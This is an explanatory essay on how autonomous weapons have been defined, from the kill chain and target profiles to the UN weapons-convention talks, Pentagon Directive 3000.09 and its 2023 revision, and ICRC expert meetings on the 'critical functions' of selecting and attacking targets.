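# Autonomy in Critical Functions: How Debates on Autonomous Weapons Came to Ask Which Decisions Run Without a Person

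## What an autonomous weapon is and how the UN talks work

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, both define the term in almost those words. The popular name, "killer robots", is misleading because these weapons do not need artificial intelligence. The definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* includes landmines, some of which work with a compressed spring, and some of the fast-firing guns that warships use against incoming missiles.

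Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons to discuss whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. They have spent a good part of that time on what "autonomous" should cover. Much of the difficulty is that an attack involves several tasks, and a machine can take over some of them and leave the rest to people.

### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for attacking a target that turns up at short notice. Airmen call the sequence the "kill chain".

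- Find: sensors or observers detect something that may be a target. Commanders have to tell them beforehand what to look for.
- Fix: staff establish what the thing is and where it is, precisely enough to shoot at it. Most of what people mean by "identifying" a target happens here.
- Track: sensors stay on the target. If they lose it, staff go back to fixing it, and perhaps to finding it.
- Target: staff decide what effect they want and which weapon should produce it. They check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to bystanders and obtain approval. This can be the longest step.
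- Engage: someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who fires.
- Assess: staff work out whether the strike succeeded and whether to repeat it.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike during the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the spot. US soldiers captured Saddam alive that December. The last twelve minutes went as planned, so the failure probably came earlier, in finding, fixing or tracking the target. A person who controls only the moment of firing acts on any mistakes made in those earlier steps.

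None of the six steps is called "select", although that word is central to most definitions of autonomous weapons. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that in military practice people select targets gradually, applying one test after another to a pool of candidates until a few remain. On this account, selection begins when a commander decides what kind of thing is worth attacking, long before any sensor detects anything.

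Machines can do all six steps. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted. It can search, detect, evaluate threats, track, fire and check whether it has destroyed the target, all without any action by its operator. Other weapons automate fewer steps. A missile that locks on to an aircraft the pilot has already picked does the tracking, but nothing that the ICRC would count as autonomous targeting. Decision-support software can do part of the finding and fixing by recommending targets, but it applies no force, and both Sari and the ICRC treat it as a separate subject.

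Even with the Phalanx, people have decided that it should shoot at incoming missiles. According to Sari, a person usually chooses the category of target, and the machine finds individual targets within it. He points out that if "selection" includes choosing the category, no existing weapon fully automates selection. If the word means only finding the individual target, the machine does all of it, and the definition leaves out the person's choice of category.

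### Sensors and target profiles

An autonomous weapon uses a description of its target to determine when to apply force. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, sets out the process in three stages: sensors produce data about the surroundings, the machine compares the data with a stored set of conditions, and if they match, it applies force. The set of conditions is the target profile. An ordinary shell needs no such description, because the gunner aims it at a place and time where they believe the target to be.

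A target profile can use only what the sensors measure. Many landmines use weight, certain torpedoes use sound, some anti-armour munitions use the shape of a heat source, and some anti-missile systems use a radar signature. In Article 36's illustration, an anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than about 150 kg. The designer of the anti-personnel mine had an enemy soldier in mind, but its profile also fits a farmer, a cow and a car.

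Every weapon of this kind has a gap between what the user intends to hit and what fits the profile, though the size of that gap varies a great deal. A profile based on the sound of one particular enemy ship will match almost nothing else, but one based on engine heat will match civilian cars as well as armoured vehicles. If a heat-based weapon fires only once, each extra civilian car in the area lowers the chance that it hits anything military. Designers can narrow the profile, but then the weapon may miss real targets whose readings differ slightly from the expected pattern. If machine learning produced the profile, people may be unable to tell which features of an object trigger the weapon, which makes false matches hard to predict.

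Some participants in the talks have proposed adding exceptions to the profile, so that a weapon would hold its fire if it detected, say, an ambulance. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that people and things are civilian unless attackers have evidence otherwise. A weapon that spares only what it can recognise as protected makes civilians responsible for being recognisable.

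Because these weapons rely on profiles, the person who activates one may also not know what it will strike, or when or where. Suppose a soldier launches a loitering munition to patrol ten kilometres of road for two hours in search of a certain type of truck. The munition is a drone that circles until its sensors find a match and then dives on it. The soldier knows the profile, the stretch of road and the time limit, but not which truck will come along, when it will arrive, or who will be standing beside it. The uncertainty grows with the area and the running time, and it shrinks where few things could match. If the machine's software can alter the profile during the operation, the soldier cannot be sure even of the profile. The ICRC thinks that machine-learning weapons of this sort would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal.

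### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons often describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of steps from finding a target to attacking it. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has picked or approved. The US category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups selected by an operator, comes close to this. With a person *on* the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. With a person *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

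According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons now in use and can call off an attack. Mines are the main exception, because nobody watches a buried mine, and it may keep working for years after the army that laid it has left.

The three labels are useful but imprecise. The ICRC notes that a weapon may select and engage targets so fast that its user has no real chance to prevent harm to civilians. An operator who has half a second to press a stop button is on the loop in name only. The labels also don't reflect what the person knows, since someone who approves a target after studying live video and someone who approves a line on a screen are both in the loop.

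### Three rules for anyone who attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones. It places duties on the people who plan and launch attacks, and three of its rules come up repeatedly in the Geneva talks.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and it also protects soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them defenceless. For objects, much depends on whether their military character is permanent. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front is one only while they are using it. A target profile that matches the truck will still match it the next day, when a family may be inside. People are even harder to classify. The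 ICRC observes that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender might look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it and fire.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on time and place, so an attack on a radar truck that would be lawful in an empty field could be unlawful beside a school at midday.

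The rule of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warn civilians when circumstances permit, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. In the ICRC's view, the rule can count against using an autonomous weapon at all. The law may require a different weapon if that weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and using it is feasible.

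Lawyers disagree about when the user of an autonomous weapon has to satisfy these rules. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so the user must be sure then that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period of operation. This is feasible for a ship's gun firing at missiles on the open sea, but close to impossible for a munition searching for trucks near a town, which is why the ICRC wants tight limits on targets, area and duration. Sari thinks that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the machine has found that object. The proportionality judgement has to wait as well, since it requires a verified target.

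Sari's reading fits the purpose of verification better, because checking a category of targets does not check a particular truck. But part of a legal duty would then fall due when the machine may be the only thing observing the target. The ICRC avoids this problem by limiting these weapons to situations where any match would be a lawful target, which rules out many uses that armed forces want.

### How the talks reach decisions

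The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, which has 128 states parties, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes the convention's purpose as banning or restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains mostly general provisions. The bans and limits are in five protocols, separate agreements annexed to the convention that each cover one kind of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

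States join each of the convention's protocols separately. In July 2023, the convention had 126 parties, of which 109 had joined the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 the protocol on explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, but it would bind only the states that chose to join it. Supporters of a ban often cite the laser protocol, which states adopted in 1995, before anyone had used a blinding laser in battle.

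The parties took up "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has worked on the subject since 2017. The group is open to every party, and states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may also take part. It cannot make law, but it drafts text and reports to the parties, who meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. The United Nations (2025) gives the group's task as formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase leaves open whether the result becomes a protocol, a political declaration or something weaker, so governments that want a treaty can work on the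 same draft as those that do not.

Consensus means that a text passes without a vote if no party objects, so a single state can block it. This also applies to procedure. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes the parties' meeting of November 2024, at which Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if each non-governmental organization could speak just once, informally, after the states had finished. Austria, Germany, the United States and others refused. The parties could not settle the dispute by vote, so they lost most of the first of their three days and held the rest of the meeting informally. Varella writes for a disarmament campaign and blames Russia, but United Nations records show the same problem at the 2025 conference on the mines protocol, which ended without an agreed agenda.

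A serious argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the big military powers in the talks, since a treaty without them would leave out many of the weapons that worry the treaty's supporters. Varella reports that Brazil accepted this argument in 2024 but added that it should not excuse endless delay. States can also act through the UN General Assembly, which takes votes. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. The following month, the CCW's review conference gave the GGE two more years and left open whether the result will be binding.

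The definition of an autonomous weapon matters a great deal under such a rule because any government can block a text that might cover a weapon it already owns. Article 36 thinks some governments probably prefer a narrow definition for that reason. The definition is also hard to write because, as the ICRC notes, some existing weapons are autonomous only in certain modes. The same gun can fall inside the definition when its crew sets it to fire by itself and outside it when they pick each target. In 2016 the ICRC based its definition on what a weapon does without a person. Governments have argued over that approach since, and they are still divided on whether autonomy is a property of a weapon or of particular functions in a particular use.

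## Before 2014: sorting whole machines by how autonomous they are

Before the Geneva talks, most people who classified these weapons gave each machine a single label for how much it could do without a person. Engineers used numbered scales, campaigners asked where the human stood in the loop, and the British defence ministry asked how much the machine understood. By the end of 2012, the Pentagon's advisers had rejected the numbered scales, and the Pentagon had defined autonomous weapons by two functions, selecting and engaging targets.

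### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from research on underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. In simplified form:

1. The person makes the decision, and the computer only carries it out.
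2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer picks an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer picks an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then reports what it did.
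8. The computer reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer reports only if its program determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At level 5, the weapon needs a person's approval to fire. At level 6 it fires unless a person objects, so it will shoot even if the operator looks away or the radio link fails.

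The scale works well for a single decision but badly for a machine that performs several tasks. A drone might take off, follow its route, steer around storms and fly home if it loses contact, while its crew studies the video, picks each target and fires. It would be at about level 7 in flying, but at level 1 in attacking, or level 2 if software outlines the vehicles in the picture. Any single number for the whole drone would be misleading. A 7 would suggest that it attacks on its own, a 1 would suggest that people fly it by hand, and the average, 4, would describe neither task. A rooftop gun turret that fires at whatever its radar matches unless a guard stops it might get much the same average, because people have to carry it everywhere, even though it can fire without a person's agreement and the drone cannot.

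Sheridan later helped to fix this. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level of automation. With their model, an engineer can record that a drone's software gathers images by itself and does some of the analysis but leaves the choice of target to the crew.

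### "Losing Humanity" and the loop

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone built them. The call accompanied *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The two groups argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone responsible would weaken the law's power to deter.

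*Losing Humanity* sorts robotic weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. Because the label "on the loop" can hide how little control a person has, the report also counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is so limited that the person makes no real difference. This rule covers a weapon whose operator has half a second to press a stop button, but someone still has to judge how much supervision is enough.

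The strongest practical argument for labels like these is that a ban has to name what it prohibits. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each named a kind of weapon that people could picture and that governments could count and destroy. A rule about functions is harder to enforce, because an inspector looking at a gun cannot tell which setting its crew will use in battle. A single label is also easy to teach to soldiers and explain to voters, which is part of why similar rating scales for AI agents appeal to people today.

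The labels also helped the campaign by separating fully autonomous weapons from drones. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, observed that people had been confusing the two, and drones were then the subject of a separate, bitter argument. *Losing Humanity* classed remotely piloted drones as in-the-loop weapons and focused on weapons that would attack without a human command. A government could therefore support a ban without giving up its drones.

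A state that backed the ban could also keep its existing defensive guns. *Losing Humanity* treats systems such as the Phalanx as automatic defences and a step towards autonomy. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) likewise describes fully autonomous weapons as not yet existing. This was sensible politics, since weapons that nobody owns are easier to ban. But if an autonomous weapon is one that selects and fires at targets without a person, the Phalanx already qualifies. Calling the gun "automatic" kept it out of the ban but did not identify any step of the attack that was left to its crew.

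### The British threshold

The UK Ministry of Defence distinguished automated from autonomous systems much more explicitly, and set a much higher bar for autonomy. In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), it called a system automated if it follows preset rules in response to its sensors, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. An autonomous system must be able to understand higher-level intent and direction, and then choose among courses of action to achieve the desired result without depending on human oversight.

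Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to keep the enemy off a bridge until nightfall. The lieutenant can block the road, destroy the bridge or park a tank in view of it. If the two sides agree a ceasefire at noon, the lieutenant will know that the order no longer serves its purpose. A machine that could do all this would be autonomous in the British sense. A missile that circles over the bridge and dives on anything that looks like a truck would be automated, even though it finds its own targets.

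Under this definition no existing weapon was autonomous, not even the Royal Navy's Phalanx guns. The ministry kept the definition in its 2017 doctrine, where it declared that Britain had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any, a commitment that did not require it to give anything up.

The high bar has some merit because it reserves the word "autonomous" for machines whose individual actions people cannot predict from the rules, and unpredictability is a large part of what worries commanders and lawyers. But a machine can cause the harms that led to talks on these weapons in Geneva without understanding anything. A mine understands nothing, so it cannot tell a farmer from a soldier. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence found the British definition out of step with those of most other governments and urged ministers to change it.

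### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, made the most direct criticism of grading whole machines in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and concluded that they did little to help people design autonomous systems. In a set of slides, the Board wrote, "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

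The co-chairs gave three reasons in the memo that introduces the report. They thought that levels direct too much attention to the computer and too little to how it works with its operator. Two drones with identical software would have the same level even if a rested crew flew one and an exhausted operator flew the other along with three more. The co-chairs also objected that levels wrongly imply that machine intelligence comes in separate grades, and that a designer can build a type of vehicle to operate at one grade for a whole mission. The drone that flies itself but fires on command is a counterexample to the last idea, because its level changes when the crew begins an attack.

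Instead of levels, the task force proposed that designers state which mental tasks the person does and which the computer does. The division could differ between phases of a mission and between echelons. For example, the person flying one aircraft might hand the computer tasks that the commander directing many aircraft would keep. Designers would also have to explain what they gained and lost by each choice.

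All this rests on the Board's modest definition of autonomy, which *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) quotes as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within set limits, "self-governing". *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012) summed it up as automating a particular function within programmed limits. The Board's slides listed the belief that autonomy means independent thought and action as a common misunderstanding. The British ministry had required something close to that the year before, so two allied defence establishments were using the same word for very different things.

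The Board wanted more autonomy, which affects how far its advice applies to treaties. It thought the armed forces were underusing proven functions such as automatic landing, route planning and returning to base after losing contact, and it blamed poor design, uncoordinated research and rushed deployment. A scale that doesn't help engineers might still work in a treaty, where a crude category can be acceptable if it covers the right weapons. But the objection about missions does apply to law. A person may control a weapon in one phase of a mission and not in another, so a rule that classifies the weapon once, at the factory, may miss the phase in which it attacks by itself.

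### Directive 3000.09

Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the Pentagon issued the first policy any country had published on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it "can select and engage targets" with no further action by a human operator. Selecting a target means determining that a particular target or group of targets is to be engaged. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the policy, later discussed its successor in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

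The directive's second category is semi-autonomous weapons. These may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer themselves to the target, as long as a person decides which targets to engage. The drone that flies itself and fires on command is therefore semi-autonomous, and the roof turret is autonomous even though it cannot move.

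This definition avoids the problem of averaging unlike tasks, because flying no longer counts. But the directive still sorts whole weapons. The word "can" makes the definition depend on what a weapon is able to do, so a gun that can select its own targets is classified as autonomous even when its crew aims every shot.

The policy does not ban anything. The Pentagon required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the directive does not define and that later competed in Geneva with "meaningful human control". It allowed three groups of weapons to go through ordinary procurement:

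- semi-autonomous weapons;
- autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

Any other weapon needed the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before deployment. An autonomous weapon that hunts people would need this approval, but the directive does not prohibit it. The Pentagon's science advisers made the same point in a later report, quoted in C4ISRNET (2016), a defence trade publication. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted a broad ban, wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the policy looked at first glance like a "stony rejection"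 of its demand.

### The 2023 revision

The Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023 with a longer text under the same number. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), Garamone, writing for the Pentagon, said that the core had not changed and that the update reflected new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment. Outsiders largely agreed that the core was the same. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, found clarification rather than substantial change. Human Rights Watch (2023) also saw no radical change, and for that reason called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

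The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word. It drops "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person, so the omission seems to have no effect. Its other changes are more substantial.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target selection | The *determination* that a target is to be engaged | The *identification* of a target for engagement |
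| Specific target group | No definition | One particular formation or flotilla; a type of tank or aircraft does not count |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles | Must not pick new targets if the radio link fails | No such rule |
| Limits that an engagement must respect | Time | Time, geographic area and other operational constraints |
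| Emergency waiver of senior review | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |

Under the 2012 wording, a commander who sent out a munition to destroy any tank of a certain model might have claimed to have selected a "specific target group" and called the weapon semi-autonomous. The 2023 definition of that term rules this out. Under it, choosing a category of target does not count as selecting a target, which settles, for the United States at least, a question Sari raises about selection.

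The switch from "determination" to "identification" makes the definition of selecting less clear. Determining that something is to be engaged is a decision, whereas software can identify a truck by matching its outline to a stored profile. The 2023 directive still allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify *potential* targets while a person selects among them, so identifying and selecting cannot be quite the same. Yet it defines selecting as a kind of identifying. The words "for engagement" most likely imply the decision to engage, but the directive does not explain this.

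The missing rule about radio links probably matters less than it appears to, because a drone designed to pick its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode. The 2023 directive requires senior review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes unless an exemption applies. Still, designers no longer have a plain instruction about loss of contact, a foreseeable failure.

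The loop also survives in American military language. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes revised targeting doctrine that contrasts "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. The future systems would be at roughly level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, a presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

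## 2014–2016: the Red Cross asks which functions run without a person

The Pentagon wrote its 2012 directive to tell its own officials which weapons required senior approval. The ICRC needed a definition for the talks on autonomous weapons that governments were about to hold in Geneva. Some governments had future machines in mind, while others were thinking of guns already on their ships. Between 2014 and 2016, the ICRC built its definition on almost the same two functions as the directive, selecting and attacking targets, and called them "critical functions".

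### Two expert meetings

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in a 2011 report on the law of war. From 26 to 28 March 2014, it held a meeting in Geneva with 13 independent experts and representatives of 21 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The ICRC (2014) published its summary of the meeting on 9 May, four days before the first UN meeting on the subject.

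For this meeting the ICRC defined autonomous weapons as weapons that can independently select and attack targets, and it listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets as the four critical functions. One speaker noted that aircraft had used autopilots for many years, while people still directly controlled target selection and attack for the vast majority of weapons. Another said that much of the work on autonomy had gone into "non-critical functions" such as route planning, take-off, landing and sensor control.

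When British and American officials explained their policies, participants noticed that the two covered different weapons. The British policy set the bar for autonomy so high that it left out every weapon in service, while the American policy also covered existing weapons. Officials from both countries could apply the ICRC's wording to the same gun because it does not depend on what a machine understands.

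The list of critical functions was still changing in 2014. Just before the UN meeting, in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), Kathleen Lawand, the head of its arms unit, named only "identifying and attacking targets". Later that year, the ICRC's statement *Meeting of States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* listed searching for, identifying, selecting and attacking targets. The second list begins earlier in an attack, because a weapon that searches starts work before anyone knows whether there is a target, whereas identifying starts with an object that someone or something has already found.

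In the same statement the ICRC asked governments to concentrate on current or foreseeable weapons and to avoid unrealistic scenarios. This was a change of emphasis from the mandate for the talks, which appears in UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* and covers "emerging technologies". A government could read that phrase as allowing it to discuss future weapons and leave out its own arsenal.

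The ICRC held its second meeting on 15 and 16 March 2016 in Versoix, just outside Geneva, with representatives of 20 states and 14 individual experts. An entire session dealt with weapons already in use. Both meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The ICRC's summaries therefore do not name the speakers, although several of them published their own accounts alongside the 2016 summary.

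### The words of the definition

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of the second meeting, defines an autonomous weapon as any "weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets "without human intervention". To select is to "search for or detect, identify, track, select", and to attack is to "use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy".

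The word "select" appears in its own explanation, so the ICRC seems to be using it in two senses. In the broad sense, selecting covers everything from the first search to the final choice. In the narrow sense, the last item in the brackets, it means choosing one object to attack. The broad sense includes the US Air Force's "find", "fix" and "track" steps but not the legal checks in its "target" step.

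This omission makes sense, because a ship's gun does not estimate civilian harm. It also shows why the ICRC was worried. A weapon can meet the definition without making any of the legal judgments an attack requires, and there may be nobody to make them between the sensor finding something and the weapon firing. People then have to make them all before they switch the weapon on.

The phrase "search for or detect" includes weapons that wait for a target, such as a seabed mine, which detects but does not search. The ICRC did not say whether a machine must perform all four tasks in the brackets. Its examples suggest that the last one, selecting the target, is decisive. In them, a torpedo that picks out a submarine by itself is autonomous, while a weapon that only follows a target chosen by a person is not.

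"Attack" is broad too, since it includes force against objects as well as people, and "neutralize" could cover putting a radar out of action without blowing it up. The UN talks, by contrast, have "lethal" in their title. One participant at Versoix argued that the air-defence weapons under discussion were not lethal because they fire at rockets and aircraft rather than at people, but the ICRC's definition does not depend on whether a weapon is lethal.

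The definition also requires that a weapon both select and attack targets without human intervention, so a gun that finds its own targets but needs a person to fire it is not autonomous. The word "can" in the definition means that a weapon is classified by its capability, as in the Pentagon's directive. The ICRC lists the Harop and the Switchblade, two loitering munitions that can attack either by themselves or under remote control, among weapons with some autonomy in their critical functions. Supervision does not change the classification, because an operator who could stop the weapon but does not has not intervened.

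### The argument for starting with functions

*Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for the UN meeting that April, points out that the rules on attacks bind human combatants, who cannot transfer their obligations to a machine. The rules cover what people attack and how, so a drone's crew can still comply with all of them when software lands the aircraft. But if software picks out a truck and fires at it, the crew must have complied beforehand, when they knew less.

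The moral argument concerns the same two functions. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a statement to the second UN meeting, the ICRC asked whether it is morally acceptable for a machine to make life-and-death decisions. It relied on an old clause in the law of war that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The ICRC treats this as a separate test, so a weapon might satisfy every targeting rule and still be unacceptable because no person decided on the individual death.

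From this the ICRC concluded that the difference between "highly automated" and "fully autonomous" weapons mattered less than people thought. Both raise the same three questions. Can the weapon select and attack targets lawfully in the circumstances for which its users intend it? If it appears to break the law, can a person or a state be held responsible? And is it ethical to let a weapon select and attack targets at all?

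Engineers gave the ICRC some support. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told the Versoix meeting that people tend to call familiar technology "automatic" and new technology "autonomous". He traced autonomous weapons back to the aerial torpedoes of the First World War, which had no human guidance after launch. All three speakers in his session agreed that no clear line separated the two terms, although one of them was the ICRC's own adviser, Neil Davison.

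According to the ICRC's background paper for the meeting, some weapons already perform both functions. Armed forces have used some air-defence weapons of this kind since the 1980s, the paper reports, and at least 30 states own such weapons. Governments have generally treated these weapons as lawful, so it should be possible to identify which features of the weapons, and of the way people use them, make them acceptable, and then to check proposals for new weapons for the same features.

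The ICRC's paper for the UN meeting contrasts a fixed defence gun with a weapon that roams among civilians. A lawyer might find the gun's effects predictable enough for its operator to take responsibility for them, but not the roaming weapon's. Both weapons perform the same functions, so the answer depends on limits such as place, time and type of target.

This is a good way to find out which factors matter, but it does not show how much of each is acceptable. A gun that runs for an hour may be fine and a munition that searches for targets for a month may not be, but experience with the gun does not show where to set the limit between them. Long use is also weak evidence that a weapon is acceptable, since armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them.

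Some participants also doubted that these two functions are the only ones that matter. One speaker described a ground robot that may attack only one specific object but is free to choose its own route, and drives through a village to get there. The harm comes from navigation, which the ICRC treats as non-critical. The speaker proposed programming limits on movement as well. That seems right, though a robot carrying supplies would raise much the same problem, so the example may be more about large vehicles than about weapons.

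### What the 2016 meeting heard about existing weapons

C-RAM is a land-based air-defence system built around a version of the Phalanx gun. US forces identified the need for it in Iraq in 2004, to protect people from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Speakers at Versoix explained that a commander decides when to activate it, oversees it while it runs and can switch it off at any time. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones where the gun will fire. Bullets that miss destroy themselves.

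Participants asked whether C-RAM's speed left people enough time to intervene. A speaker replied that the system ran only for limited periods. That leaves fewer chances for a mistake, but it does not give the operator more time to stop one. The speaker also said that nobody had reported collateral damage in 11 years. That is a good record for a weapon that had dealt with hundreds of attacks, but it depends on what people reported, and the main speaker on the system worked for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

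Other air defences had a more mixed record. Israel's Iron Dome intercepted almost 90% of its targets but had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. Another speaker said that the Patriot had apparently hit its own side twice in 13 engagements during one period of operations. Both systems work in settings that the ICRC considers relatively simple.

The session also showed that the usual labels help little. Brian Hall of the Joint Chiefs classed counter-rocket, artillery and mortar systems (C-RAM) as semi-autonomous, since they mix automation with human decisions. Ajey Lele, of the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in India, spoke next and classed them as fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets. Hall was counting the commander's decision to switch the system on and Lele was describing what happens afterwards, so they did not seem to disagree about what the machines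 do.

**Vehicle protection.** Israel's Trophy defends tanks and other armoured vehicles against rockets and missiles. Its radar detects an incoming munition, and the system fires small metal balls at it only if the computer calculates that the munition will hit the vehicle. Crews normally leave Trophy on for a whole journey, so it may be active for much longer than C-RAM. The speaker knew of no reported civilian casualties in five years of use. When a participant asked about mounting it on an uncrewed vehicle that might lose its radio link, the speaker said that nobody should use it with unreliable communications, and that an operator who did would be accountable.

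**Sentry guns.** Sentry Tech, another Israeli system, is a gun on a pillbox that uses sensors to detect and identify people. It alerts operators at a distant control station, who decide whether to fire. The speaker said that it fired only by remote control, and a participant said the same of South Korean sentry guns. The ICRC's background paper, however, describes South Korea's aEgis guns as capable of selecting and attacking people either by remote operation or autonomously. It also warns that a software change might be enough to let weapons that already find their own targets attack without a person's decision.

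Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State universities, surveyed more than 230 missiles and bombs from the five largest arms exporters. For almost every feature, she recorded only whether a weapon had it, and she did not grade how autonomous the weapon was. A missile that matches an object to its target library and then fires therefore counted as a one. She found no weapon that could set its own goals, and she suggested that "detection" was often a better word than "selection" for what these weapons do.

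Roff thought that loitering munitions could become much more autonomous, because they search an area instead of flying to a point. Her examples still had a person in the loop, but their range and endurance show what might be at stake if that changed. The Hero 30, which targets people, had a range of 40 km and could fly for 30 minutes. Germany's TARES had a range of 200 km and could fly for four hours. The ICRC's background paper in the same report, which relied on limited public sources, instead lists TARES among munitions that select and attack targets with their own sensors, so the two accounts differ on whether it meets the definition.

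Sea mines had the least supervision. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American mine that is no longer in service, sat tethered to the seabed until it recognised the sound of a submarine, then fired a torpedo at the submarine. Nobody can communicate with mines like this after laying them. According to the speaker, some shut down after a set number of weeks and others stay active until the battery runs out. Armed forces rely on the mines' stored library of sounds to spare civilian ships, and states tell each other where they have laid mines.

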